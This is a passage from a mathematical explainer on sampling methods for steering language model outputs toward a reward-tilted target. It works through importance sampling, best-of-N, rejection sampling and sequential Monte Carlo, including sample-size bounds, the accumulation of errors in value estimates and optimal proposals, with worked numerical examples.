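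$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^2] = (1+v)^H.$$

The variance of a complete sample's weight is $(1+v)^H - 1$, which grows exponentially with the length $H$. This variance equals the chi-square divergence of the target from the base model.

The effective sample size follows directly. Dividing the top and bottom of its definition by $N^2$ gives

$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{N} = \frac{(\text{average weight})^2}{\text{average squared weight}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + D_{\chi^2}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} = \frac{1}{(1+v)^H}.$$

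The approximation requires enough draws for both averages to stabilize. The true ESS is at least 1 if any weight is positive, so when the formula gives a value below 1, the weights have usually degenerated.

| Variance of each factor | ESS/N at H = 10 | ESS/N at H = 100 | ESS/N at H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (factors typically 10% away from 1) | 0.91 | 0.37 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 (about 32% away) | 0.39 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴² |
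| 0.5 (about 71% away) | 0.017 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷⁷ |

The last row describes the strings without a c. The factor is 3/2 for an a or b and 0 for a c. For a yes/no reward like this one, ESS/N is the fraction of draws that pass.

The number of samples needed stays bounded as outputs get longer if the factors approach 1 fast enough. With $v = c/H$, for example, $(1+v)^H$ never exceeds $e^c$. If half of a model's solutions to each problem of some kind are correct, however long they are, then every correct solution has a ratio of 2 and half the draws are useful.

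### About exp(KL) samples

The variance can overstate the number of samples needed, because a few extremely rare outputs may account for most of it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a result based on the KL divergence instead. Let $L = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the average of $\log \rho$ over outputs of the target, and let $s$ be the typical spread of $\log \rho$ around that average. Roughly $e^{L}$ samples are necessary and sufficient, up to a factor of $e^{O(s)}$ in either direction. The result is informative only when $s$ is small compared with $L$.

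For the upper half, suppose the program wants the average of some function $f$ under the target, and estimates it by $I_N(f)$, the average of $f(y)\rho(y)$ over its draws. With $N = e^{L+t}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|I_N(f) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]\big| \le \|f\| \left( e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}\!\big(\log\rho > L + t/2\big)} \right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root-mean-square of $f$ under the target. The error is small once $t$ is large and well above the spread $s$.

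The lower half has a short proof. Since $\rho$ averages 1 under the base model, Markov's inequality implies that a single draw has a ratio above $e^{L-t/2}$ with probability at most $e^{-(L-t/2)}$. With only $N = e^{L-t}$ draws, the probability that any of them exceeds this level is at most $e^{-t/2}$. If $t$ is well above $s$, nearly all outputs of the target have ratios above this level. The program has then almost certainly drawn nothing typical of the target, so no rule for choosing among its draws can return a typical output.

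For example, take outputs of 100 bits, a uniform base model, and a reward factor that multiplies by 7/3 for every 1, so that the target makes each bit 1 with probability 0.7. Here $L \approx 8.2$, so $e^L$ is about 3,700, but $s \approx 3.9$, so shifting the exponent by up to one spread either way gives anything from 77 to 180,000. The theorem becomes more precise on a logarithmic scale as outputs get longer, because $L$ grows in proportion to $H$ and $s$ only in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$.

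The variance-based estimate is $1 + D_{\chi^2} = 1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis cite a proof by Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos, Sanz-Alonso and Stuart that a number of this order is enough, but it can be far more than necessary. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) shows that the KL-based estimate can be arbitrarily more accurate than the variance-based one.

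For a yes/no reward the two estimates agree, because every acceptable output has the same ratio $1/Z$, so $s = 0$ and $e^L = 1 + D_{\chi^2} = 1/Z$. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show that when estimating a small probability such as $Z$, the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1 if and only if $\rho(y)/N$ tends to zero (in probability) for $y$ drawn from the target. When the program samples directly from the base model, this means that $NZ$, the expected number of successes, must grow without limit. The chance of seeing no successes is 37% when $NZ = 1$ and 5% when $NZ = 3$. Estimating $Z$ with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 expected successes.

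Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example in which very long outputs need few samples. The target is the uniform distribution over paths that go up or right from one corner of an $n \times n$ grid to the opposite corner. The proposal picks each step by a fair coin flip until the path reaches an outer edge, after which the rest of the path is forced. Here $e^L \approx \sqrt{\pi n}/4$, which is only about 44 for a path of 20,000 steps. The ratios stay moderate because the proposal is already close to the target.

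It is hard to tell from the draws alone whether there are enough. Suppose the base model chooses uniformly among a million outputs, and the target assigns half its probability to one of them and splits the rest equally among the others. A program that draws 1,000 outputs will miss that one output 99.9% of the time. All its weights are then equal and its ESS is 1,000, the maximum, although it has missed half of the target's probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this example to show a weakness in their own proposed check, the average share of the total weight held by the heaviest draw. A large share reliably indicates too few samples, but a small share doesn't guarantee that there are enough.

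### The same collapse in weather forecasting

Statisticians met this problem earlier in weather forecasting, where a particle filter (SMC used to track a changing system) weights simulated atmospheric states by how well they fit new observations. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, study a single such update, which is importance sampling with the forecast as proposal. They prove that the largest normalised weight tends to 1 as the dimension $d$ grows, unless the number of particles $N$ grows very fast. In the Gaussian case, this collapse occurs whenever $\log N$ grows more slowly than $d$.

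A log weight is a sum of about $d$ terms, so it is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ is a constant. Among $N$ normal draws, the highest two typically differ by about $1/\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations. The heaviest particle therefore outweighs the next by a factor of roughly $\exp(\sigma\sqrt{d/(2\log N)})$. Adding particles narrows this gap slowly, because the factor depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. In simulations, Bengtsson and colleagues increased $N$ as $d^{2.5}$, from 316 particles in 10 dimensions to 100,000 in 100 dimensions, and the largest weight still moved towards 1.

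For text, $H$ takes the place of $d$, although many tokens may hardly affect the reward. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) states the requirement in terms of an effective dimension, and finds that the sample size must grow faster than exponentially in it. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (2013) proposes a way to avoid this problem in weather models, which routinely have around ten million dimensions. Distant parts of such a system are only weakly correlated, so a filter can work locally. A single score for a finished text doesn't show which part of the text earned it, so a program can't use that score to work locally.

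### The cost of exact sampling

Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the target, while importance sampling with finitely many draws only approximates it. The program draws an output $y$ from the base model, accepts it with probability $\rho(y)/C_{\text{seq}}$, and otherwise tries again. Here $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of target to base-model probability, and the sequence-level coverage $C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \rho(y)$ is its largest value over complete outputs. Because $\rho$ averages 1 under the base model, each draw is accepted with probability $1/C_{\text{seq}}$ on average, so the program needs $C_{\text{seq}}$ draws on average to produce one sample.

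For a yes/no reward, this means drawing until an output passes, and $C_{\text{seq}} = 1/Z$. For the c-free strings, that is $1.5^H$, or about 58 draws at $H = 10$ and $4 \times 10^{17}$ at $H = 100$. For other rewards, the program also needs the largest possible reward factor. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that instead estimates $Z$ from a first batch of draws. The number of draws is still proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the TV error can be made as small as desired.

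| Measure of cost | c-free strings, H = 10 | c-free strings, H = 100 | 100 bits, each 1 with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(KL) | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3,700 |
| 1 + chi-square | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 million |
| C_seq | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

In the bit example, $C_{\text{seq}}$ is enormous because of the string of 100 ones, which even the target almost never produces. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a bound on the largest ratio is unrealistic for long outputs unless the reward is yes/no. They instead use the share of the target distribution whose ratio exceeds a threshold $M$. In the example, strings with 80 or more ones have ratios above about 8 million but make up only 1.6% of the target. Rejection sampling that caps ratios at about 8 million would therefore be within 0.016 of the target in TV,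 and would need one fifty-millionth as many samples as the exact method.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the exponential tilt keeps $C_{\text{seq}}$ below $e^{1/\beta}$ at any length. But a fixed $\beta$ can leave long outputs almost unsteered, and the target then needs few samples only because it hardly differs from the base model. At $H = 100$, lowering $\beta$ until half the target's outputs are c-free raises $C_{\text{seq}}$ to about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

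### Why cleverer selection cannot remove the cost

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for some problems, any algorithm needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$. The algorithm can sample from the base model and evaluate the reward of any complete output, but it gets no scores for partial outputs.

In the proof, the base model is uniform over strings of $H$ bits, and the good outputs are a random set $S$ containing a fraction $10/C$ of all strings, for some large number $C$. Strings in $S$ have reward 1, all others have reward 0, and $\beta = 1/\log C$, so each string in $S$ gets a reward factor of $C$. The normalising constant is then between 10 and 11, no ratio exceeds $C$, and the target puts at least 90% of its probability on $S$.

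In a second problem, every reward is 0, so the target is the uniform distribution. An algorithm can tell the two problems apart only by testing a string in $S$. If it makes at most $C/40$ evaluations, the chance that it tests such a string, averaged over the choice of $S$, is at most $C/40 \times 10/C = 1/4$. For some choice of $S$, its output distributions on the two problems are therefore within 1/4 of each other in TV. The two targets differ by at least 0.8, because one puts at least 90% of its probability on $S$ and the other at most 10%. The outputs therefore can't both be within 1/4 of their targets, since the targets would then be within 3/4 of each other. An algorithm needs more than $C/40$ evaluations to be within 1/4 of the target on both problems for every choice of $S$.

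This worst-case bound doesn't apply to every target with a large $C_{\text{seq}}$, as the bit example shows. It also assumes that the algorithm has no information about the reward except the scores it requests. A program given the rule "no c" can avoid writing c. For a reward such as "this proof is valid", nobody has an equally simple rule to follow while writing, so the hidden-set problem is a closer comparison.

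### How far best-of-N can move the base model

Best-of-N doesn't aim at a fixed target, so the useful question is how far it can get from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To derive this, order all outputs by reward and give each an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is its base-model probability. Sampling from the base model is then the same as drawing a uniform number $u$ and returning the output whose interval contains it. Best-of-N draws $N$ such numbers and keeps the largest, which has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is

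$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/N$. Going from numbers back to outputs merges all the points in an interval, and merging can only reduce a KL divergence. Earlier papers had used the formula as an exact value, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound.

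With $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and every tenfold increase in $N$ adds about 2.3 nats. The target of 100-letter c-free strings is 40.5 nats away, and reaching that distance would take at least $10^{18}$ draws. Best-of-N also can't multiply any output's probability by more than $N$, because it can return an output only if that output appears among the $N$ draws.

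The number of complete samples needed depends on how often the base model succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its output distribution conditional on success has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats from its original distribution.

| Chance that one draw succeeds | Distance to the successful outputs, in nats | Average draws until a success | Chance that best-of-1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
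| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 0.99996 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1 million | 0.001 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ (c-free, H = 100) | 40.5 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In the top two rows, 5.9 nats is more than enough. The true divergence is often well below the bound. Beirami and colleagues consider two equally likely outputs with different rewards, where the divergence of best-of-N from the base model never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is. They observed a similar effect with Gemma 9B on prompts that allow little variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", where the bound was already loose at about 20 draws.

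The divergence can stop growing before the program has found the best output. In another of their examples, the best of five outputs has probability $10^{-4}$ and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off near 1.4 nats, the value for always returning the second-best output. It rises again only at around 10,000 draws, when the best output starts to appear, and eventually reaches 9.2 nats.

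Comparisons against the base model can hide this kind of failure. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-N output beats a fresh base-model output at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, counting ties as half, and approaches that limit when each possible output has low probability. The best of nine draws can therefore win nearly 90% of comparisons. But on a problem where almost every attempt is wrong, the selected output may be the most plausible wrong answer, even if the reward is accurate.

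Sampling until an output passes a threshold uses computation better than drawing a fixed number $N$, because it can stop early on easy prompts. Beirami and colleagues find that it gives higher reward for the same computation, while best-of-$N$ has a higher win rate for the same KL divergence. Both methods still need an average of $1/p$ draws per success.

A program that can score unfinished text may need fewer samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that for blockwise best-of-N the KL bound applies to each block, so the total KL divergence can grow in proportion to the number of blocks. Suppose a program writes a 100-letter string in ten blocks, draws 200 candidates for each block, and keeps a candidate without a c whenever there is one. It finishes with a c-free string about 74% of the time and generates only as many letters as 200 complete strings contain.

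## Why do small scoring errors build up when one sequence is guided step by step?

Blockwise selection still discards most of what it generates. With the exact value function $V^*$, a program could write a single sequence and discard much less. At each step it would draw a continuation from the base model and accept it with probability proportional to its value, redrawing after each rejection. This takes at most $C_{\text{act}}$ draws per step on average, where the step-level coverage $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest ratio of target to base-model probability for any single next step. For the c-free strings $C_{\text{act}} = 1.5$, so a 100-letter string requires drawing about 150 letters, while rejection sampling on complete strings needs $4 \times 10^{17}$ strings. In practice the program has only an estimate $\hat V$, and small errors in it can accumulate over a long output.

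### The correction that a single sequence discards

Guiding a single sequence amounts to SMC with one particle, so its importance weights have no effect. Write $\mu$ for the distribution this produces, and $A$ for the base model's average of $\hat V$ at the next step:

$$\mu(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})}{A(y_{1:h-1})}, \qquad A(y_{1:h-1}) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h-1}, v).$$

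Golowich and colleagues call this proposal locally optimal. Multiplying over all the steps, with the true reward factor at the last one, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{\hat V(\varnothing)}{Z} \prod_{h=1}^{H} w_h, \qquad w_h = \frac{A(y_{1:h-1})}{\hat V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The product of the weights $w_h$ is the correction that the output needs, up to a constant.

The most common form of this guidance keeps outputs in a format such as JSON. The program blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so $\hat V$ is 1 for text that can still become legal and 0 otherwise. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe it as widely deployed in production, including in the OpenAI API. This method discards the base model's total probability for the legal tokens at each step,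 whereas SMC steering multiplies these totals over the steps and keeps the product as a weight.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) observes that most steps in structured output only produce formatting, and that often just one token is legal. The program writes that token no matter how low its probability is under the base model. If that probability is 1%, outputs that pass through this step become 100 times too common relative to outputs without such a step.

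Keeping the weights would add little computation when the program can score every possible next token, because the program has already computed the sum $A$ to rescale, as *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out. The simplest way to use the weights is to draw several guided sequences and weight each one, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes.

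### How fast the error can grow

Zhu and Lu measure the quality of $\hat V$ by its Bellman error, the amount by which the estimate at one step disagrees with its own average at the next. The Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon$ if every weight $w_h$ lies between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$. They prove that

$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu, \pi^*) \le 2H\varepsilon.$$

The proof bounds the error added at each step. The intermediate target for texts of length $h$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\hat V$. To reach the next target exactly, the guided step would have to start from texts drawn in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}A$. Since $A$ and $\hat V$ differ by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$, the two starting distributions are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other in TV. Taking the same random step from two distributions can't move them further apart, so each step adds at most $2\varepsilon$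 to the error.

TV never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2H)$, which is 0.5% for 100 steps and 0.05% for 1,000. Zhu and Lu add that when $\varepsilon$ is far enough below this threshold, a population with the same proposal may do no better than one sequence unless the number of particles grows about as fast as $H$. It doesn't follow from the theorem, as they also conclude, that guidance is too weak to bring a meaningful improvement when $\varepsilon$ is above the threshold, because an upper bound above 1 is compatible with any amount of error.

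The constant is also larger than necessary. Reweighting a distribution by factors between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$ moves it by at most $\varepsilon/2$ in TV, so the same argument bounds the total by $H\varepsilon/2$.

The error can still grow in proportion to $H$. Suppose the base model generates random bits and every string has reward factor 1, so the target is uniform. For strings beginning with 0, let $\hat V$ start too low and rise by a factor of 1.01 per step until it reaches 1 at the end. For strings beginning with 1, let it start too high and fall to 1 by the same factor per step. The Bellman error is only 0.01, but at $H = 100$, $\hat V$ is about seven times as high after an initial 1 as after an initial 0, so the guided sequence starts with 1 about 88% of the time. The TV error is 0.38, compared with 0.045 at $H = 10$.

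### An estimate that is never more than 10% wrong

In that example, the one-step disagreements were small even though the value of the first bit had a large error. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can accumulate even when $\hat V$ is close to $V^*$ for every partial output. In their version of the c-free strings, $\hat V$ equals $V^*$ unless the latest letter is an a, in which case it equals $(1+\delta)V^*$. The guided program then writes a with probability $(1+\delta)/(2+\delta)$ at each step instead of 1/2, which is 0.524 when $\delta = 0.1$.

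Only the number of a's distinguishes the two distributions, so the TV error is the distance between two binomial distributions. A normal approximation gives

$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu, \pi^*) \approx 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{H}}{2(2+\delta)}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Length H | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided | TV error |
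|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the standard deviation is only 50 letters, so the guided average is nearly five standard deviations too high. The discarded weights would correct this. At each step before the last, an a multiplies the string's weight by about 0.955 and a b multiplies it by about 1.05, so a string with too many a's would lose weight.

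The error here grows with $\sqrt{H}$, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove a lower bound of that order. Their general upper bound, for any $\hat V$ within a factor of $1+\delta$ of $V^*$, is $H\sqrt{2\log(1+\delta)}$. Adding up KL divergences gives a tighter one. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, each step adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log^2(1+\delta)$ to the KL divergence of $\mu$ from $\pi^*$. Since $2D_{\text{TV}}^2 \le D_{\text{KL}}$,

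$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu, \pi^*) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{H}\,\log(1+\delta).$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 0.48. If outputs become four times as long, $\log(1+\delta)$ must be halved to keep the bound constant, which for small errors means roughly halving $\delta$.

Every guided string is still free of c's and earns the full reward, so the accumulated error doesn't matter to someone who needs only one legal string, but it can matter a great deal to someone who wants a representative sample. At $H = 10{,}000$, at least half of the target's probability lies on strings that the guided program produces less than 1/80,000 as often as it should.

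Rohatgi and colleagues also tested the task with trained value estimates, for text lengths $H$ from 5 to 10. For each length, they trained a small neural network on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 base-model strings, and used the exact reward at the last letter. They drew ten times as many guided samples as there are c-free strings, and repeated each setting ten times. The estimated KL divergence from the target grew with $H$. Sampling noise doesn't explain this growth, because with this many samples the estimate would be about 0.05 nats at every length tested, even for a perfect sampler. The experiment confirms that ordinary training errors can accumulate, but ten letters is very short compared with a language model's outputs.

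### Scores that arrive one step late

In the second counterexample of Rohatgi and colleagues, guidance has no effect at all. The base model writes random bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and $\beta = 1/H$. The reward factor is then $e$ raised to the number of 1s, and the target makes each bit 1 with probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$. The value estimate is correct but late:

$$\hat V(y_{1:h}) = V^*(y_{1:h-1}).$$

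This $\hat V$ is always within a factor of 2 of the true value. But when the program chooses bit $h$, the estimate is the same for 0 and 1, so rescaling leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The average reward stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.73. The KL divergence from the target is about 0.12 nats per bit, or 12 nats at $H = 100$. Using the exact reward for the finished string would correct only the last bit.

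The late estimate still contains useful information. One step later, the discarded weight is 1.46 if the previous bit was a 1 and 0.54 if it was a 0. A program that could delete text could use this weight to identify which bits to reconsider, and Rohatgi and colleagues build their backtracking method on this idea.

A delay like this can arise from training. In another of their tasks, the base model writes blocks of bits. All but the last bit of each block are random, and the last is 1 if the others contain an odd number of 1s. An output earns the reward only if every block ends in 0. The program must therefore choose the second-to-last bit to make the number of 1s even, which requires knowing whether the count so far is odd or even. This is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, whereas checking the last bit is easy. During training with eight blocks of five bits, the estimates became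 accurate at the ends of blocks well before they became accurate one position earlier.

Between those two points in training, the guided program is effectively guessing each block and gets it right about half the time, so its chance of completing ten blocks in one attempt is about 1 in 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues designed the task to produce this problem, but they argue that language has a similar structure because a complete segment of text is often easier to score than an unfinished one.

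### Estimates that are consistent from step to step

Errors don't accumulate during decoding if $\hat V$ satisfies the same recursion as $V^*$, so that its value at each step equals its average at the next. Every discarded weight is then 1. $\hat V$ is the exact value function for a slightly wrong reward factor, $\hat V(y_{1:H})$, and the guided sequence samples exactly from the target tilted by that factor. If $\hat V$ is within a factor of $1+\delta$ of $\tau$ on complete outputs, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the TV error is at most $\sqrt{2\log(1+\delta)}$, whatever the length. A direct calculation tightens the bound to $\delta/(2+\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this lowers it from 0.44 to about 0.05.

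A value estimate trained by regression has no particular reason to satisfy the recursion. One way to guarantee it is to fine-tune a copy of the base model, $\tilde\pi$, and define the estimate through the ratio of the two models:

$$\hat V(y_{1:h}) = \hat V(y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{\tilde\pi(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The recursion holds because the probabilities of $\tilde\pi$ sum to one. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) calls this an implicit value function, whereas an explicit one is a separately trained scorer for partial texts. Rohatgi and colleagues cite evidence that implicit value functions guide individual steps better, and suggest that consistency is the reason.

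The guarantee has limited use because guiding the base model with this estimate reproduces $\tilde\pi$, which the program could get by running the fine-tuned model directly. If the program uses the ratio from one pair of models to steer a different model, the recursion generally no longer holds exactly.

The guarantee also assumes that the value function is accurate on complete outputs, where the implicit value is a product of $H$ ratios. Suppose the fine-tuned model generates a with probability 0.524 and b otherwise. Its implicit value function is perfectly consistent, yet at $H = 100$ the value of a string of all a's is nearly 14,000 times that of a string of all b's. The output has the same excess of a's as before, but the error accumulated in training instead of decoding.

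Implicit estimates aren't always better in practice either. *Merge and Guide* (2025) compared the two kinds on tasks that balance several objectives, and explicit value models often achieved better trade-offs. Training one of the fine-tuned models on humour preferences was so unstable that it ended early, and the implicit values derived from that model were noisy. The explicit models learned to predict rewards by ordinary regression, which was more stable.

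## How much does a better proposal help?

Accurate scores only help a program choose among continuations it has already drawn. Suppose a proof needs a particular lemma next, and the base model writes that lemma once in 1,000 attempts. A population of 32 particles drawn from the base model will miss the lemma about 97% of the time, even if $\hat V$ equals the true value function $V^*$. This problem is called proposal mismatch, which means that the proposal rarely produces steps that are likely under the target.

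### Step-level and sequence-level coverage

The step-level coverage $C_{\text{act}}$ measures the worst mismatch at any single step when the base model is the proposal:

$$C_{\text{act}} = \max_{h,\,y_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})} = \max_{h,\,y_{1:h}} \frac{V^*(y_{1:h})}{V^*(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

If the proof can't succeed without the lemma, this ratio is 1,000. The sequence-level coverage $C_{\text{seq}}$ is the largest product of these ratios along a complete output, so it can be as large as $C_{\text{act}}^H$.

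It reaches that size in a simple case. Suppose the base model generates random bits, and the reward factor is 1 for the string of all 1s and 0 for every other string. Each bit is 1 with probability 1 under the target and 1/2 under the base model, so $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and $C_{\text{seq}} = 2^H$. The last two columns compare rejection sampling on complete strings with rejection sampling on each bit using the exact $V^*$.

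| H | C_act | C_seq | Average bits drawn, complete strings | Average bits drawn, bit by bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³² | 200 |

SMC with the base model as proposal also does well here. At each step about half the particles draw a 0 and get zero weight, and resampling replaces them with copies of the rest. A run fails only if every particle draws a 0 at the same step. With 20 particles and 100 steps, about one run in 10,000 fails, and each run generates only 2,000 bits. This efficiency depends on the scores, and if $\hat V$ were 1 for every unfinished string, SMC would again need about $2^H$ particles.

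Golowich and colleagues prove a bound on the error of SMC that combines both requirements. With the base model as proposal,

$$D_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}}{N}} \left( H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*_h \,\|\, \hat\pi_h)} \right),$$

where $\pi^*_h$ is the target's distribution over the first $h$ steps and $\hat\pi_h \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\hat V$ is its approximation. The chi-square terms measure the quality of the scores, and $C_{\text{act}}$ multiplies the whole squared error. If $C_{\text{act}}$ is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many particles, however good the scores are.

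$C_{\text{act}}$ can be too pessimistic because it is a worst case. Suppose half of the base model's outputs start well and always succeed, while the other half start badly and succeed only if they then take a step of probability 0.001. Then $C_{\text{act}}$ is 1,000, although $C_{\text{seq}}$ is only about 2 and the target starts badly only 0.1% of the time. Golowich and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that caps the ratio and adds to the error the share of the target where the ratio exceeds the cap.

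In real language models, $C_{\text{act}}$ is enormous and practically impossible to compute, so Golowich and colleagues used the KL divergence per token instead when they tested how mismatch affects SMC's sampling error. The base model was Qwen3-0.6B with a prompt asking for a short story. Each of the 50 targets was the same model with a prompt asking for that story in a particular style, such as a news article. $V^*$ was therefore the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two prompts, so the scores were exact. With 32 particles and 32 tokens, the sampling error was clearly larger for styles further from the base prompt.

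### The proposal with the least weight variance

A program doesn't have to draw from the base model. For a fixed text so far, the incremental weight of a next step $v$ is

$$w(v) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\hat V(v)}{q(v)\,\hat V_{\text{prev}}},$$

where $\hat V(v)$ is the value estimate after adding $v$ and $\hat V_{\text{prev}}$ is the estimate before. The average of $w$ under $q$ is $A/\hat V_{\text{prev}}$, with $A = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\hat V(v)$, for any proposal that can produce every step with a positive score. Minimising the variance therefore means minimising the average square. Since $q$ sums to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

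$$\sum_v \frac{\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\hat V(v)\big)^2}{q(v)} \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\hat V(v)\Big)^2 = A^2,$$

with equality exactly when $q(v) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\hat V(v)/A$. The best proposal is thus the base model multiplied by the value estimate and rescaled. Zhao and colleagues call it the twist-induced proposal.

The proposal is the same as in token-wise guidance, and again the weight doesn't depend on which step the program draws. Weights can still differ between particles with different texts, and resampling uses those differences to correct errors in $\hat V$. If $\hat V = V^*$, the $N$ particles are independent exact samples.

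The proposal is optimal only for one step and for the given $\hat V$. If $\hat V$ is 1 for every unfinished string, the optimal proposal is the base model. If $\hat V$ is far too low for a good continuation, the program rarely draws that continuation, and the few particles that contain it later get very large weights.

The computation required depends on what counts as a step. When a step is one token, the program can compute $A$ by summing over the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues design their value network to score every next token in one pass, as a language model does when it computes next-token probabilities. The final reward may come from a separate network that can't do this, so they use a learned approximation in the proposal for the last token. They then multiply the weight by the ratio of the true reward factor to the approximation.

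Using a process reward model this way takes much more computation if the model scores one text at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need 100,000 evaluations per particle for each token. When a step is a block of 20 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible blocks, too many for any program to compute $A$ by enumeration.

### Sampling the best proposal by accepting and rejecting

A program can draw from this proposal without computing $A$. Golowich and colleagues do so in an algorithm they call SMC with rejection sampling. To build the population at step $h$, the program repeats the following until it has accepted $N$ texts:

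1. Pick one of the $N$ texts from the previous step at random.
2. Extend it by one step drawn from the base model.
3. Accept the result with probability $\hat V(y_{1:h}) / \big(\eta\,\hat V(y_{1:h-1})\big)$, and otherwise discard it.

The constant $\eta$ must be at least the largest one-step increase in $\hat V$, so that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. From a given starting text, the accepted steps follow the best proposal. The chance of acceptance is $A/(\eta\hat V_{\text{prev}})$, which is proportional to the text's importance weight, so texts with higher weights contribute more particles. The accept/reject rule therefore replaces both weighting and resampling.

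Golowich and colleagues prove that the error of this algorithm satisfies

$$D_{\text{TV}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt N} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*_h \,\|\, \hat\pi_h)}.$$

This bound is zero when $\hat V$ is exact, even for a single particle, unlike the bound for ordinary SMC. If every chi-square divergence is at most $1/H^2$, the bound is $1/\sqrt N$ at any length.

Ordinary SMC with the base model as proposal is worse in this case. In the paper's example, the base model writes random bits and each 1 doubles the reward factor, so the target makes each bit 1 with probability 2/3. The program has the exact $V^*$, but the number of particles that draw a 1 still varies around half from step to step. An extra 1 raises the share of the total weight on 1s by less than a missing 1 lowers it, so the average share is slightly under 2/3, or about 0.651 with ten particles.

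This small bias affects every bit. At $H = 100$ the TV error with ten particles is about 0.13, and at $H = 10{,}000$ it is about 0.89. Keeping the error at 0.13 for the longer strings takes about 100 particles, because the number needed grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$. Rejection sampling avoids the bias because the program accepts or rejects each draw without comparing it with the other particles.

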